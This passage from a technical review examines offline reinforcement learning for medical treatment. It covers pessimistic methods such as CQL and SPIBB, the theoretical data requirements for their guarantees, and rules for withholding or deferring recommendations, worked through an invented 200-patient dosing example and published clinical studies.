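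It is harder to tell from the experiments whether the guardian improves treatment. Yan and colleagues compared eight methods, including CQL with and without the guardian, on sepsis records. They estimated patient outcomes by simulating treatment courses with a model that predicts each next state from similar past cases.

| Method | Agreement with clinicians | Estimated mortality | Average reward |
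|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | – | 6.32% | 73.5 |
| CQL | 78.9% | 4.86% | 93.3 |
| CQL with guardian | 90.9% | 5.53% | 110.3 |
| Model-based learner with safety limits | about 0% | not available | 7.7 |
| Same learner with guardian | 54.9% | 1.38% | 111.0 |

The guardian raised CQL's reward, which measures organ function, but also raised its estimated mortality. Both also rose with a second version of CQL, where estimated mortality went from 4.81 to 5.17 per cent. These mortality increases are about as large as the variation between training runs, so they are weak evidence of harm, but the results give no evidence that the guardian reduces deaths. The guardian may have raised estimated mortality by bringing the policy closer to clinicians' treatment decisions, which had a higher estimated mortality.

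The comparison also does not test the main argument. When Yan and colleagues add the guardian to CQL, it checks the policy's next action in a next state from the records. A real patient was in that state, so the check mostly works as a further limit on actions. It does not cover states that the policy could reach but the records lack.

The model-based learner does simulate such states, and the guardian greatly improved its results. Without the guardian, however, this learner had no protection against unsupported states or actions. None of the eight methods combined this learner with a limit on actions alone, so we cannot tell from the results how much of the improvement came from restricting states. Plots of the simulated patients suggest that CQL without the guardian drifts away from the recorded states, although the plots compress 13 measurements into two dimensions, which can distort distances.

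The headline result, a 78 per cent reduction in estimated mortality, comes from the guarded model-based learner, which was trained in a simulation built from the records and evaluated in the same type of simulation. A policy can learn to exploit errors in such a simulation, and similar errors can then inflate its score in the evaluation. The guardian should reduce this risk by keeping the policy where the simulation is based on more data, but confounding in the records would affect both the training and the score.

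## What theory guarantees when records are sparse

Conservative methods all have a setting for caution, such as the $\alpha$ of CQL or the minimum count of SPIBB. In the 200-patient example, different settings led to different doses. Theory can show how far a cautious learner may fall short of a better policy, given the number of records. The results support caution as a principle, but the numerical guarantees need far more records than hospitals have.

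### Choosing the best lower confidence bound

The theoretical literature calls this kind of caution *pessimism*. For each action, the learner calculates a value that the true average outcome is unlikely to fall below, called a lower confidence bound, and then takes the action with the highest bound. For outcomes between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality provides a bound that holds whatever the distribution of outcomes. With $n$ records, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that the true average is no lower than

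$$\text{recorded average}-\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}}\;\approx\;\text{recorded average}-\frac{1.22}{\sqrt n}.$$

| Action | Recorded average | Lower bound, 200 patients | Lower bound, 20,000 patients, same shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Low dose | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| High dose | 1.00 | −0.22 | 0.88 |

With 200 patients the rule recommends no drug, and with 20,000 it recommends the high dose. The bound of −0.22 means only that a single record rules nothing out under this inequality. If the shares and survival rates stay the same as the data grow, the rule starts recommending the high dose at about 2,900 patients, when 14 or 15 people have received it and all have survived.

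Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, prove that choosing the action with the highest recorded average reward can fail even when the best action dominates the records. For any data set size of at least 500 records, there is a problem in which the best action makes up more than 90 per cent of the records, yet the learner's expected reward is almost 0.3 below that of the best action, on a scale from 0 to 1. Such problems exist even for very large data sets because a rarely recorded action can still look better by luck.

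The lower-bound rule avoids this for a simple reason. Let $r(a)$ be the true average outcome of an action, $\hat r(a)$ the recorded average, $b(a)$ the penalty and $\hat a$ the action that the rule picks. If every recorded average is within its penalty of the truth, then for any other action $a$

$$r(\hat a)\;\ge\;\hat r(\hat a)-b(\hat a)\;\ge\;\hat r(a)-b(a)\;\ge\;r(a)-2b(a).$$

So the chosen action is at most $2b(a)$ worse than $a$. This bound depends only on the penalty for $a$, the action used for comparison, however poorly the data support the other actions.

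The penalties must be somewhat larger if all three averages in the example are to be within their penalties of the true survival rates at once, with 95 per cent probability: 0.12 for no drug, 0.35 for the low dose and 1.55 for the high dose. The rule's survival rate is then guaranteed to be at most 0.23 below that of no drug and at most 0.71 below that of the low dose. The bound for the high dose is 3.09, which guarantees nothing because two survival rates cannot differ by more than 1. These bounds depend only on the counts, so they can be calculated before anyone looks at the outcomes.

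### Support along the path of a good policy

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) extends the rule to sequences of decisions. The algorithm starts at the last decision and works backwards. At each step it estimates the action values, subtracts a penalty $\Gamma_h(s,a)$, and passes the best penalised value back to the step before.

In the example, the value carried back from the last decision is 0.61, the lower bound for no drug. Waiting has 200 records, so the algorithm subtracts a further 0.09, which gives waiting a value of 0.52. Early treatment has 300 records, so its value is 0.80 − 0.07 = 0.73, and the algorithm correctly recommends treating early.

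Suppose the penalties are large enough to exceed the estimation error for every state and action at once. Jin and colleagues prove that the learned policy $\hat\pi$ then falls short of the best policy $\pi^*$ by at most

$$2\sum_{h}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

The expectation is taken over the states and actions that patients would pass through under the best policy, so uncertainty about other treatments adds nothing to the bound. When rewards and transitions are linear in known features, no algorithm can improve on this bound in the worst case by more than a factor that depends mainly on the number of features and decisions.

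But the sum grows with the number of decisions. If a treatment course has ten decisions and the best action has 180 records at each, the bound is at least 2 × 10 × 0.09 = 1.8, which is more than the largest possible difference in survival probability, 1.

Each guarantee is useful only under some condition on support. The bound from Jin and colleagues holds without one, but it shrinks as records accumulate only if the data include the best policy's path. In a table of states and actions, this means that the count for each step on the path must grow in proportion to the number of recorded treatment courses. The loss then falls in inverse proportion to the square root of that number, so halving the loss takes four times as much data.

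Rashidinejad and colleagues measure support with a single number, $C^*$, the smallest constant for which

$$\frac{d^{\pi^*}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}\le C^*\quad\text{for every } s \text{ and } a.$$

Here $d^{\pi^*}$ is how often the best policy would visit a state and take an action there, and $\mu$ is how often that combination appears in the data. $C^*$ is 1 if the data come from the best policy itself, and infinite if the best policy ever takes an action that no clinician took in the same state. For the single decision in the example, $C^*$ is 1.1 if giving no drug is truly best, 10.5 if the low dose is, and 200 if the high dose is. The simplest version of their theorem requires the number of records, $N$, to be at least $8C^*\ln N$. With 200 patients, this minimum is 47, 446 and about 8,500 respectively, so the theorem applies only if giving no drug is best. With 20,000 patients, it applies in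 all three cases.

Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration*, use a threshold instead. Their algorithm estimates each state-action combination's share of the records and assigns a value of zero to any combination whose share is below a threshold $b$. They prove that the learned policy comes close to the best policy among those that rarely leave the supported combinations. A lower threshold admits more policies but weakens the guarantee for all of them, because the error bound contains a term proportional to $1/b$.

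This condition applies to states as well as actions, so it also excludes very rare types of patient. For these patients, BCQ can allow a recorded action on the basis of one or two records. Liu, Agarwal and colleagues built small decision problems where this matters. As the data grew, rare events began to appear, and existing methods did worse until much more data was available. On a simulated hopping robot, they added to BCQ only a filter that ignored roughly the rarest 2 per cent of states. Plain BCQ learned a good policy but lost it with further training, while the filtered version kept it. This is more direct evidence for restricting states than Yan and colleagues' sepsis experiments, though it comes from one robot task and five training runs.

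Giving untried doses a value of zero is only cautious if no outcome can score below zero. Gottesman and colleagues' sepsis reward was negative for death, so a dose nobody had tried would look better than a dose after which most patients died. A hospital using this method would first have to shift the rewards so that the worst outcome scores zero.

### Close to the best supported policy, not the best treatment

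Suppose the high dose would save every patient in the example. With only one record of that dose, a pessimistic learner recommends no drug, and 30 per cent of patients die when they could have been saved. All three guarantees still hold, because they either compare the learner with what the data support or become too loose to rule out this loss. Liu, Agarwal and colleagues' method is provably close to the best policy overall only if some optimal policy stays almost entirely within the supported states and actions.

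A supported policy can still be better than current practice. In the example, clinicians treated 300 of 500 patients early, and 381 of the 500 (76 per cent) survived. Treating everyone early has an estimated survival rate of 80 per cent, based on 300 records. Jin and colleagues argue more generally that the learned policy can outperform the policy that produced the data, because frequent but poor decisions in the records do not weaken its guarantee.

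The guarantees also assume that there is no confounding. Jin and colleagues require that each recorded outcome and next state depend only on the recorded state and action, in the same way as in the process being modelled. If confounding explains the high dose's perfect record, the lower bound of 0.88 applies to outcomes among patients like those who were given that dose, not to the outcomes it would produce in patients generally.

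### What the SPIBB theorem requires in numbers

SPIBB comes with a different kind of guarantee, that the new policy is unlikely to be much worse than the clinicians' own behaviour. According to the theorem in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, with probability at least $1-\delta$ the loss compared with the behaviour policy is no more than

$$\zeta=\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_{\min}}\ln\frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}}\;-\;\text{estimated improvement}.$$

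Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $V_{\max}$ is the largest absolute value a long-run outcome can have. The last term is how much better the new policy looks in a model built from the data.

Consider a sepsis model with 750 patient groups, 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor, a discount factor of 0.99 and $\delta$ of 0.05. The logarithm is then about 533, nearly all of it from the term $2^{|S|}$, which allows for errors in the estimated chances of moving from one group to another. Without counting on any estimated improvement, keeping the loss within 10 per cent of $V_{\max}$ takes

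$$N_{\min}=\frac{32\times 533}{0.1^2\times 0.01^2}\approx 1.7\times10^{10}$$

records. That is 17 billion for each action in each patient group where the policy may depart from the clinicians' behaviour, or about twice the number of people alive.

Changing the model reduces the requirement, but not nearly enough. With a discount factor of 0.95, it falls to about 680 million. With a discount factor of 0.99 and only 100 patient groups, as in Gottesman and colleagues' study, it is about 2.6 billion. The original paper suggests that a tighter proof might halve the bound, which would cut the requirement to a quarter.

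In practice, researchers use minimum counts of about 5 to 20. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* used 10, for example. The table applies the theorem to the 750-group model, again leaving out the estimated improvement.

| Minimum count | Bound on loss, $\gamma$ = 0.99 | Bound on loss, $\gamma$ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5,843 × $V_{\max}$ | 1,169 × $V_{\max}$ |
| 15 | 3,373 × $V_{\max}$ | 675 × $V_{\max}$ |
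| 43 million | 2 × $V_{\max}$ | 0.4 × $V_{\max}$ |
| 17 billion | 0.1 × $V_{\max}$ | 0.02 × $V_{\max}$ |

Outcomes range from $-V_{\max}$ to $V_{\max}$, so no policy can lose more than $2V_{\max}$. At a discount factor of 0.99, the theorem's bound on the loss does not fall below that limit until there are 43 million records for each action and group. A hospital that sets the minimum at 10 records therefore cannot cite the theorem as evidence of safety.

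Much of this looseness comes from the proof. Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB on a grid world with 25 squares and four moves, running the experiment 100,000 times and examining the worst 1 per cent of runs. The same theorem requires about 33 million records per square and move for that problem, but in the simulations a minimum of 20 records per square and move kept even the worst runs safe. In a helicopter simulation, setting the minimum at 8 or higher improved on the existing policy even in the worst 10 per cent of runs.

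The bound is loose, but it still justifies the method's design because it requires enough records only for the changed actions, whereas the earlier theorem it extends requires them for every action in every state. It also gives the rate of improvement, since quadrupling the minimum count halves the first term. But justifying a particular threshold, such as 10, requires simulations and ordinary statistics. If ten patients received a dose and all ten survived, the 95 per cent interval for the true survival rate runs from 0.69 to 1.00. Whether a clinician would accept that range depends on the alternatives.

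The theorem also assumes that the behaviour policy is known, but hospitals have to estimate it. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) proves safety bounds for estimated policies in problems with a finite number of states. Liu, Agarwal and colleagues caution that the estimate is least reliable for rare events, which are the cases where SPIBB falls back on the estimate.

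### Why some problems need far more data

Rashidinejad and colleagues derive a lower limit on any algorithm's worst-case loss, so a better proof cannot remove the data requirement entirely. With 750 states, a discount factor of 0.99 and a $C^*$ of 2, keeping the loss at or below 10 per cent of the maximum takes about 7.5 million records in total, ignoring constant factors. This rough figure is far smaller than SPIBB's but still about 20 times the number of insulin decisions that Frost and Harris extracted.

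Sparse records can be a much bigger problem when treatment involves a series of decisions. *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lee and colleagues, 2021) compares a learner that chooses its own actions with one that receives records collected in advance. The two need similar amounts of data for a single decision, but learning from existing records can take exponentially more when actions also affect later states.

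Suppose recovery depends on five correct decisions in a row, each with 25 options, and any mistake ends the chance of recovery. If the recorded choices were random, only about one treatment course in 9.8 million would contain the full sequence. A learner that could experiment and received feedback on whether each step had worked would need at most 25 attempts per step, or 125 in all.

Clinicians don't choose at random, so the best treatment sequence may be more or less common in the records than chance would predict. If they make the right choice 90 per cent of the time at each of five steps, 59 per cent of courses contain the full sequence. At 10 per cent, only one course in 100,000 does, so $C^*$ is 100,000 even though each decision looks reasonably well supported on its own. A modest $C^*$ is therefore a strong assumption for long treatments, and an analyst cannot check it directly without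 knowing the best policy.

Fitting a function to the records, as a neural network does, is a further difficulty because offline reinforcement learning requires stronger conditions than ordinary prediction. For ordinary prediction, it is roughly enough to have data from the relevant cases and a type of function that can express the right answer. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) prove in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* that learning offline from a reasonable amount of data requires either restrictive conditions on support or stronger conditions on the function. Even for linear functions with a fixed number of features, the gap between learning offline and learning by trial can be arbitrarily large.

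Liu, Agarwal and colleagues' theorem requires the stronger kind of condition. The model must be able to express, at least approximately, the Bellman targets calculated from any action-value function it can express. Making a network more flexible does not necessarily meet this condition, because the network must then also express the targets of the functions that were added. There is no simple way to check the condition using hospital records.

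### Too much caution and hidden gaps

With sparse data, a pessimistic learner can end up recommending little more than what clinicians already do. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that as the penalty grows, the lower-bound rule ends up picking the most common action regardless of outcomes. In the 20,000-patient example, this takes a penalty only about 2.7 times as large as the 95 per cent penalty. The system would then recommend giving no drug, although all 100 patients given the high dose survived. A penalty that large corresponds to a chance of less than one in a billion that any given bound is wrong.

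Whether this collapse is harmful depends on how often clinicians choose the best action. If they do so more than half the time, picking the most common action is an excellent rule, and its expected loss falls exponentially as records accumulate. If they do so less than half the time, the rule fails completely. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that, for a single type of patient, no single penalty setting is best in both situations. With two or more types of patient and one decision per patient, the lower-bound rule can achieve close to the best possible rate in both situations with one setting.

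A policy that always takes the most common action also differs from the clinicians' behaviour. In the example, clinicians gave a drug to 10 per cent of patients, perhaps for good reasons that are missing from the records, but this policy gives it to nobody. SPIBB avoids this problem because it copies the clinicians' probabilities.

Other cautious methods can fail by favouring well-recorded states over the goal. In Laroche and colleagues' grid world, one method that planned for the worst case learned to stay in the middle of the grid, where records were most common, instead of heading for the goal. Another, which penalised rare actions, did the same when its penalty setting was 0.004 or more. It worked very well on average at 0.003, but at 0.002 or less it behaved as if it had no penalty. A treatment policy with the same fault might keep patients in a commonly recorded condition instead of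 helping them recover. Liu, Agarwal and colleagues suggest checking how often the learned policy's actions pass the support threshold across the recorded states, and lowering the threshold if they rarely do.

The opposite failure occurs when a fitted function makes a poorly supported dose look well supported. In the linear version of Jin and colleagues' method, the penalty for a dose with features $\phi$ is

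$$\Gamma=\beta\sqrt{\phi^{\top}\Lambda^{-1}\phi},$$

where $\Lambda$ summarises the features of all recorded decisions and $\beta$ sets the strength. If every dose has its own feature, the penalty depends on the number of records for that dose. If the model instead assumes that survival changes in a straight line with dose, every record counts towards every dose.

The table shows both versions applied to the 20,000 patients, with $\beta$ set to 1. The doses are evenly spaced and include a very high dose that nobody received.

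| Dose | Patients | Straight-line estimate | Penalty from the line | Penalty from the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18,000 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Low | 1,900 | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| High | 100 | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Very high | 0 | 0.87 | 0.06 | 1.00 |

Subtracting the line's penalty leaves the very high dose with the best lower bound, 0.81, so a method built to avoid unsupported actions would recommend a dose that no patient has received. With only 200 patients, the penalty for that dose would be 0.62, enough to rule it out. The penalty shrank because the hospital collected more records of other doses. A larger $\beta$ would only delay the error, since the penalty keeps falling as those records accumulate.

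The mathematics is correct if survival changes linearly with dose. If the drug becomes toxic above the high dose, the line is wrong at those doses, and there are no records there to reveal the error. Neural networks rely on similar assumptions about how outcomes vary between doses, but these are harder to inspect. One safeguard is to count the comparable records for the recommended dose separately, and to withhold the recommendation if there are too few, even if the fitted estimate supports it.

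## Rules for withholding a recommendation

A minimum count can stop a system from recommending a dose that almost nobody received, but it does not show that the remaining doses are better than current care. In the 200-patient example, with a minimum of 10 records, the system recommends the low dose, and 14 of the 19 patients who received that dose survived. At the survival rate for no drug, about 13.3 of those 19 would have survived, so the recommendation rests on a difference of less than one survivor.

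A system that only excludes actions must still pick the best of those that remain. An abstention rule can set a standard that no action meets. For example, a hospital could require the lower bound on an action's survival rate to exceed the survival rate under current care, which is 0.705 (141 of 200 patients). The highest lower bound is only 0.61, for giving no drug, so the system abstains and the clinician decides. With 20,000 patients in the same proportions, the lower bounds for the low dose (0.71) and the high dose (0.88) both meet the standard. A stricter rule would bound the difference in survival rate between the action and current care, because 0.705 is also an estimate.

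### Counts, densities, disagreement and close calls

The simplest trigger counts comparable records. Let $s_i$ and $a_i$ be the state and action in record $i$. The system withholds action $a$ from a patient in state $s$ if

$$\#\{i:\ a_i=a \text{ and } \operatorname{dist}(s,s_i)\le\delta\}<N_{\min},$$

which means that fewer than $N_{\min}$ patients within distance $\delta$ received it. A nearest-neighbour trigger fixes the number instead. It might find the tenth-closest patient who received the dose and abstain if that patient is too far away. Both triggers depend on how the designer measures distance. For a drug that the kidneys clear, a patient with failing kidneys may differ from the recorded patients on one measurement and match them on forty others. If every measurement has equal weight, the distance is small, and the trigger counts records that are not really comparable.

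A density trigger replaces the count with a smooth estimate $\hat p(s,a)$ of how common each state-action pair is, and abstains if the estimate falls below a cut-off. Smoothing lets nearby records stand in for missing ones, which can hide the gap the trigger should detect. Suppose the three options in the example are evenly spaced doses, and each record spreads over neighbouring doses in a bell curve. If the curve's standard deviation is 0.3 of a dose step, the density at the high dose is about 0.6 per cent of the density at no drug. If it is one full step, the figure is 19 per cent, nearly all of it from patients who received a different dose. A density for the patient's state alone would miss the gap completely, because the 200 patients are alike.

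Ensemble disagreement can also serve as a trigger. With $K$ models, the system withholds its preferred action $\hat a$ if too few of them rank it first:

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf 1\big[\arg\max_{a}Q_k(s,a)=\hat a\big]<v.$$

If each model trains on a random resample of the 200 records, about 63 per cent of the resamples include the one patient who received the high dose and survived, and the models trained on those resamples favour the high dose. A system that requires 80 per cent of the models to agree therefore abstains. But if a second patient had received the high dose and survived, about 87 per cent of the resamples would include at least one of the two, and the system would recommend the high dose from only two records.

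The last rule abstains if the estimated values of the two best actions are too close, meaning $Q(s,a_1)-Q(s,a_2)<m$. Used alone, it is the most dangerous of these rules, because extrapolation error widens the gap. The high dose leads the low dose by 0.26, which looks decisive. Once a support rule has removed the high dose, the low dose's lead over no drug is only 0.037, and the system would abstain with a margin of 0.05. The rule also doesn't account for the amount of data. With 20,000 patients the gap is still 0.037, so the system would still abstain, although the gap is then more than three times its standard error.

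A small gap between two treatments' estimated outcomes can mean that they work equally well or that there are too few records to tell which is better. If they work equally well, abstaining wastes a clinician's time, and the system could show both instead.

### Conformal thresholds for ventilators and care coordination

All of these triggers need a cut-off. Conformal prediction calculates one from a separate set of past cases, so that a chosen type of error occurs in at most a share $\alpha$ of new cases, where the designer sets $\alpha$. The guarantee holds if the new cases come from the same population as the old ones. Its usefulness depends on what the designer counts as an error.

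Eghbali and colleagues trained one network to estimate action values for ventilator settings and another to predict which setting clinicians would choose, with probability $P(a\mid s)$. For each recorded decision from 2,927 calibration patients, they calculated the score $1-P(a_i\mid s_i)$, which is high when the clinician's choice was surprising. The cut-off $\tau$ is roughly the score that a share $1-\alpha$ of these decisions do not exceed. The system then picks the highest-valued action from

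$$A_c(s)=\{a:\ P(a\mid s)\ge 1-\tau\}.$$

Their best results came with $\alpha$ at 0.15. The set should then contain the clinician's own choice in at least 85 per cent of new decisions. This guarantee concerns predicting clinicians' choices, and it does not show that the settings in the set are safe or beneficial. With 200 calibration patients like those in the example, the method would include only the no-drug option when $\alpha$ is 0.15, and would add the low dose when $\alpha$ is 0.05. The method works much like the share threshold in BCQ, except that the data determine the threshold.

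The 85 per cent is also an average over all patients. It would still be 85 per cent if the set contained the clinician's choice 95 per cent of the time for typical patients and 45 per cent for the fifth of patients who are atypical.

When no setting reaches the threshold, the system takes the highest-valued of all 343 combinations. This is most likely when the network cannot predict what clinicians would do, which is when a cautious system should abstain. Eghbali and colleagues present the method as more conservative in unfamiliar situations, but this fallback removes the protection. They do not report how often it was used. The system could easily be changed to abstain instead. The threshold also applies only after training, so unsupported settings can still inflate the Bellman targets of earlier decisions.

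Using a model fitted to the records, Eghbali and colleagues estimated 90-day survival at 83.9 per cent under their method, 81.7 per cent under CQL and 74.9 per cent under the clinicians' policy. They also checked that the estimated values for atypical patients stayed below 1, the highest possible return, unlike those from an ordinary Q-learner. This test is weak because an estimate of 0.9 would pass even for a patient with an even chance of survival, whose true value on this scale is 0.

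*Hybrid Adaptive Conformal Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fair Population Health Management* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2025) used a conformal threshold to withhold whole decisions. The data came from Waymark, which runs the care programme and employs the researchers, and cover 2.77 million steps in the care of 168,126 patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. At each step, a coordinator chose one of nine actions, such as a phone call or a referral. A simple model predicted the risk of an unplanned emergency visit or hospital admission, and the system masked every step with a predicted risk above about 3.8 per cent.

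The observed rate of these events was 1.82 per cent over all steps and 1.15 per cent over the 87.9 per cent that remained after masking. The masking did not prevent any events. The masked steps, where someone still has to decide how to treat the patient, had an event rate of about 6.7 per cent by subtraction and accounted for roughly 44 per cent of all the events.

The predicted risk depends only on the patient's state, so it is the same for all nine actions and cannot show that one is safer than another. Because the cut-off is a percentile of predicted risk, setting $\alpha$ at 0.10 fixes the answer rate at about 90 per cent but does not guarantee any limit on the rate of harm. Basu and colleagues describe a smaller $\alpha$ as stricter, but under their formula it raises the cut-off, so more steps receive a recommendation.

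### A bonus for abstaining

Instead of adding a trigger after training, a designer can make abstention one of the options that the learner chooses between. Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning with Abstention*, do this for a single decision between two treatments, 0 and 1, whose outcomes $Y(0)$ and $Y(1)$ lie between 0 and 1. For each patient, the policy gives one of the treatments or abstains. Abstaining earns

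$$\frac{Y(0)+Y(1)}{2}+p,$$

which is the expected result of a coin toss between the treatments plus a fixed bonus $p$. The better treatment beats a coin toss by half the difference between the two, so abstaining pays off when they differ by less than $2p$. With a bonus of 0.05, that means a difference in survival of less than 10 percentage points.

The records never show both outcomes for the same patient. The learner therefore weights each outcome by the inverse of the patient's chance of receiving the treatment they got, so a patient who had a 10 per cent chance counts ten times. It then proceeds in two stages:

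1. On half of the records, it finds the policy with the highest estimated value in a set chosen in advance, such as all decision trees with three levels. It also keeps every policy whose value is within statistical error of the best.
2. It turns each of these into an abstaining policy, which gives a treatment where it agrees with the best policy and abstains where it disagrees. On the other half of the records, it picks the abstaining policy with the highest value, bonus included.

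The system therefore abstains on patients for whom nearly equally good policies recommend different treatments. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy in the set without abstention and $\tilde\pi$ the learned one. Sawarni and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$V(\pi^*)-V^{(p)}(\tilde\pi)\ \le\ C\,\frac{d\log(n/d)+\log(1/\delta)}{p\,n\,\kappa^2}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of patients, $d$ measures the complexity of the set of policies, $C$ is a constant, and $\kappa$ is the smallest chance that any patient had of receiving either treatment. Ten times as many patients reduce this bound roughly tenfold, whereas the bound for a learner that must always choose would normally shrink only about threefold.

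Part of this gain comes from counting the bonus on the left-hand side, which no patient receives. If a coin toss replaces each abstention and the bonus is set to zero, the guarantee returns to the slower rate, which is no worse than an ordinary learner's.

The term $\kappa^2$ limits the theorem's use for unsupported doses. If clinicians give each of two treatments half the time, $1/\kappa^2$ is 4. If they give one of them 0.5 per cent of the time, as with the high dose, $1/\kappa^2$ is 40,000, and the same bound requires roughly 10,000 times as many records. If some patients could never have received one of the treatments, the theorem gives no guarantee. It therefore deals with treatments that are too similar to tell apart, but assumes adequate support. It also assumes there is no confounding.

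When an algorithm abstains in a hospital, the clinician chooses the treatment, so it is not chosen at random. Sawarni and colleagues' second algorithm therefore replaces each abstention with a baseline policy. It tests bonuses from 0 to 0.20 in increasing order and adopts the first policy whose lower bound on improvement over the baseline is above zero in held-out data. In simulations with at least 1,000 records, this method found a better policy more often than the alternatives. With 500 or fewer records, a learner without abstention did better. At a 5 per cent significance level, the false-positive rate did not exceed 5 per cent.

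The size of the bonus can also reflect how much outcomes might differ from those in the records. Sawarni and colleagues show that if the distribution of outcomes may shift by a distance of up to $\alpha$, planning for the worst case is equivalent to a bonus of $\alpha/2$. They leave open the extension from two treatments to a range of doses.

### When a mistake has no maximum cost

Because outcomes in that theory lie between 0 and 1, no single mistake can lose more than 1. *Learning When Not to Learn*, by Liaw and Plaut, removes this limit. Its learner receives one case after another and either commits to an action or abstains, which scores zero. A learner that always starts by committing has an infinite expected loss, since one early case may be catastrophic. But no method, however cautious, can learn successfully if every case is too different from familiar ones.

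Their algorithm draws a ball around a point where committing is known to be good and abstains on everything outside it. It divides the inside into small bins and abstains in a bin only if

$$\hat\mu_B+\gamma(k_B)+L\sqrt n\,w<0.$$

The terms are the average reward in the bin, a margin for having only $k_B$ observations, and a margin for how much rewards can vary within a bin of width $w$ when each case has $n$ measurements. The sum is an upper bound, so inside the ball the learner keeps acting until the evidence shows that the action is harmful. This is the opposite of the lower-bound rule for logged data, and it suits a learner that can try actions and correct itself from the results.

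Ignoring logarithmic factors and cases outside the ball, the bound on total loss over $T$ cases grows in proportion to $T^{(n+1)/(n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of measurements. With ten measurements, halving the bound on average loss per case would take about 4,000 times as many cases. A treatment system with dozens of measurements would need a much more structured definition of which patients are alike.

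### Recommending a set of treatments

When two treatments are close, the system can show both and let the clinician choose according to side effects, cost or the patient's wishes. Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, developed this for sequences of decisions. Their policy returns a set of actions $\pi(s)$ in each state, and they value it by the worst choice a clinician could make from the set:

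$$V^\pi(s)=\min_{a\in\pi(s)}Q^\pi(s,a)\ \ge\ (1-\zeta)V^*(s).$$

$V^*(s)$ is the best achievable value, and $\zeta$ is the share of that value the designer is willing to give up. A relative margin protects sicker patients. With $\zeta$ at 5 per cent, the policy can lower the chance of survival by 4.5 percentage points for a patient who has a 90 per cent chance, but by only one point for a patient who has a 20 per cent chance.

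Tang and colleagues define a set of permitted actions for each state and calculate the Bellman target from the worst action in the next state's set instead of the best action overall. The usual Q-value assumes that all later choices are optimal. If the set included every action whose usual Q-value is within 5 per cent of the best, a clinician who picked the worst permitted action at each of ten decisions could reduce the value to $0.95^{10}$, or about 60 per cent, of the best.

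They prove that a unique solution exists if rewards are never negative and no state can recur. Patients do return to earlier conditions, but adding the time since admission to the state would prevent exact repeats. The algorithm takes $V^*$ as an input, so any extrapolation error in that estimate affects its output. In the 200-patient example, $V^*$ would be 1.00 because of the high dose, and with $\zeta$ at 10 per cent the set would contain only that dose. Once a support rule has removed the high dose, the set contains two options, no drug or the low dose.

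Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Policy Learning*, use statistical uncertainty to build the set, for a single decision. For each treatment they calculate a lower bound $\hat\ell(x,a)$ and an upper bound $\hat u(x,a)$ on the average outcome for patients like $x$. They find the treatment with the highest lower bound and keep everything that might be at least as good:

$$\hat C(x)=\Big\{a:\ \hat u(x,a)\ \ge\ \max_{a'}\hat\ell(x,a')\Big\}.$$

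With the 95 per cent intervals from the example, giving no drug has the highest lower bound, 0.63. All three upper bounds (0.77, 0.91 and 1.00) exceed it, so the set contains every option, which amounts to abstaining.

A dose with almost no records has a very high upper bound, so this method hardly ever removes it from the set. A treatment's presence in the set means only that the data have not ruled it out. A clinician who read the set as a list of acceptable doses would see the untested high dose on that list. A dosing system would need to apply a support rule before showing the set.

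If the bounds are valid, the set contains at least one best treatment with probability at least $1-\alpha$. A set of every treatment always meets this guarantee. In one simulation with four treatments, Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues started from a poor policy that chose a best treatment only 35 per cent of the time. The sets produced by a conformal version of their method contained a best treatment 100 per cent of the time, but they included 3.45 of the four treatments on average.

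Another difficulty for the conformal version is that the records don't show which treatment was best for each patient, so the method uses another policy's recommendations instead. To allow for errors in these recommendations, it replaces a share $r$ of them with random treatments, which makes the sets larger. The share needed for a guarantee depends on unknown quantities, so the researchers suggest choosing $r$ by the estimated value of the resulting sets.

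They applied this to 18,538 cycles of hormone treatment before in vitro fertilisation, with six dose levels and the number of follicles as the outcome. For most patients, the method returned a set of several doses. Lowering $r$ removed the high doses first and kept the middle ones. A clinician could then choose the lowest dose in the set to reduce the risk of overstimulating the ovaries, which the outcome measure does not capture.

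The value of a set depends on who chooses from it. For the set of no drug and the low dose, the estimated survival rate is 0.718 if the choice is random and 0.704 if clinicians choose the two options in the same proportions as in the past. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues applied the bounds method to 32,480 trauma records, where the choice was whether to give a massive transfusion. Their system deferred on 15 per cent of new cases. Its estimated value was close to that of the clinicians, as were the values of all the other methods the researchers tested, so there was no clear evidence that its recommendations in the other 85 per cent would improve survival.

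### Deferring now or at the next decision

Methods for *learning to defer* divide cases between a model and a human decision-maker. When decisions are repeated, the timing of deferral also matters. Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, point out that earlier methods treat each decision separately and ignore its long-term effects. Their method learns a model of how patients respond and, at each step, compares the value of deferring now with the value of deferring one step later.

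In the invented example, patients do better if the system hands over the earlier decision than if it recommends waiting and hands over the last decision. Their expected survival rate is 0.76, the overall rate under current care, in the first case and 0.705 in the second.

Using the same comparison, the designer may be able to keep a withheld dose from distorting earlier advice by giving abstention its own value in the Bellman target, equal to the expected outcome of the fallback. The target for waiting then drops from 1.00 to 0.705, below the 0.80 value of early treatment, so the system correctly recommends treating early.

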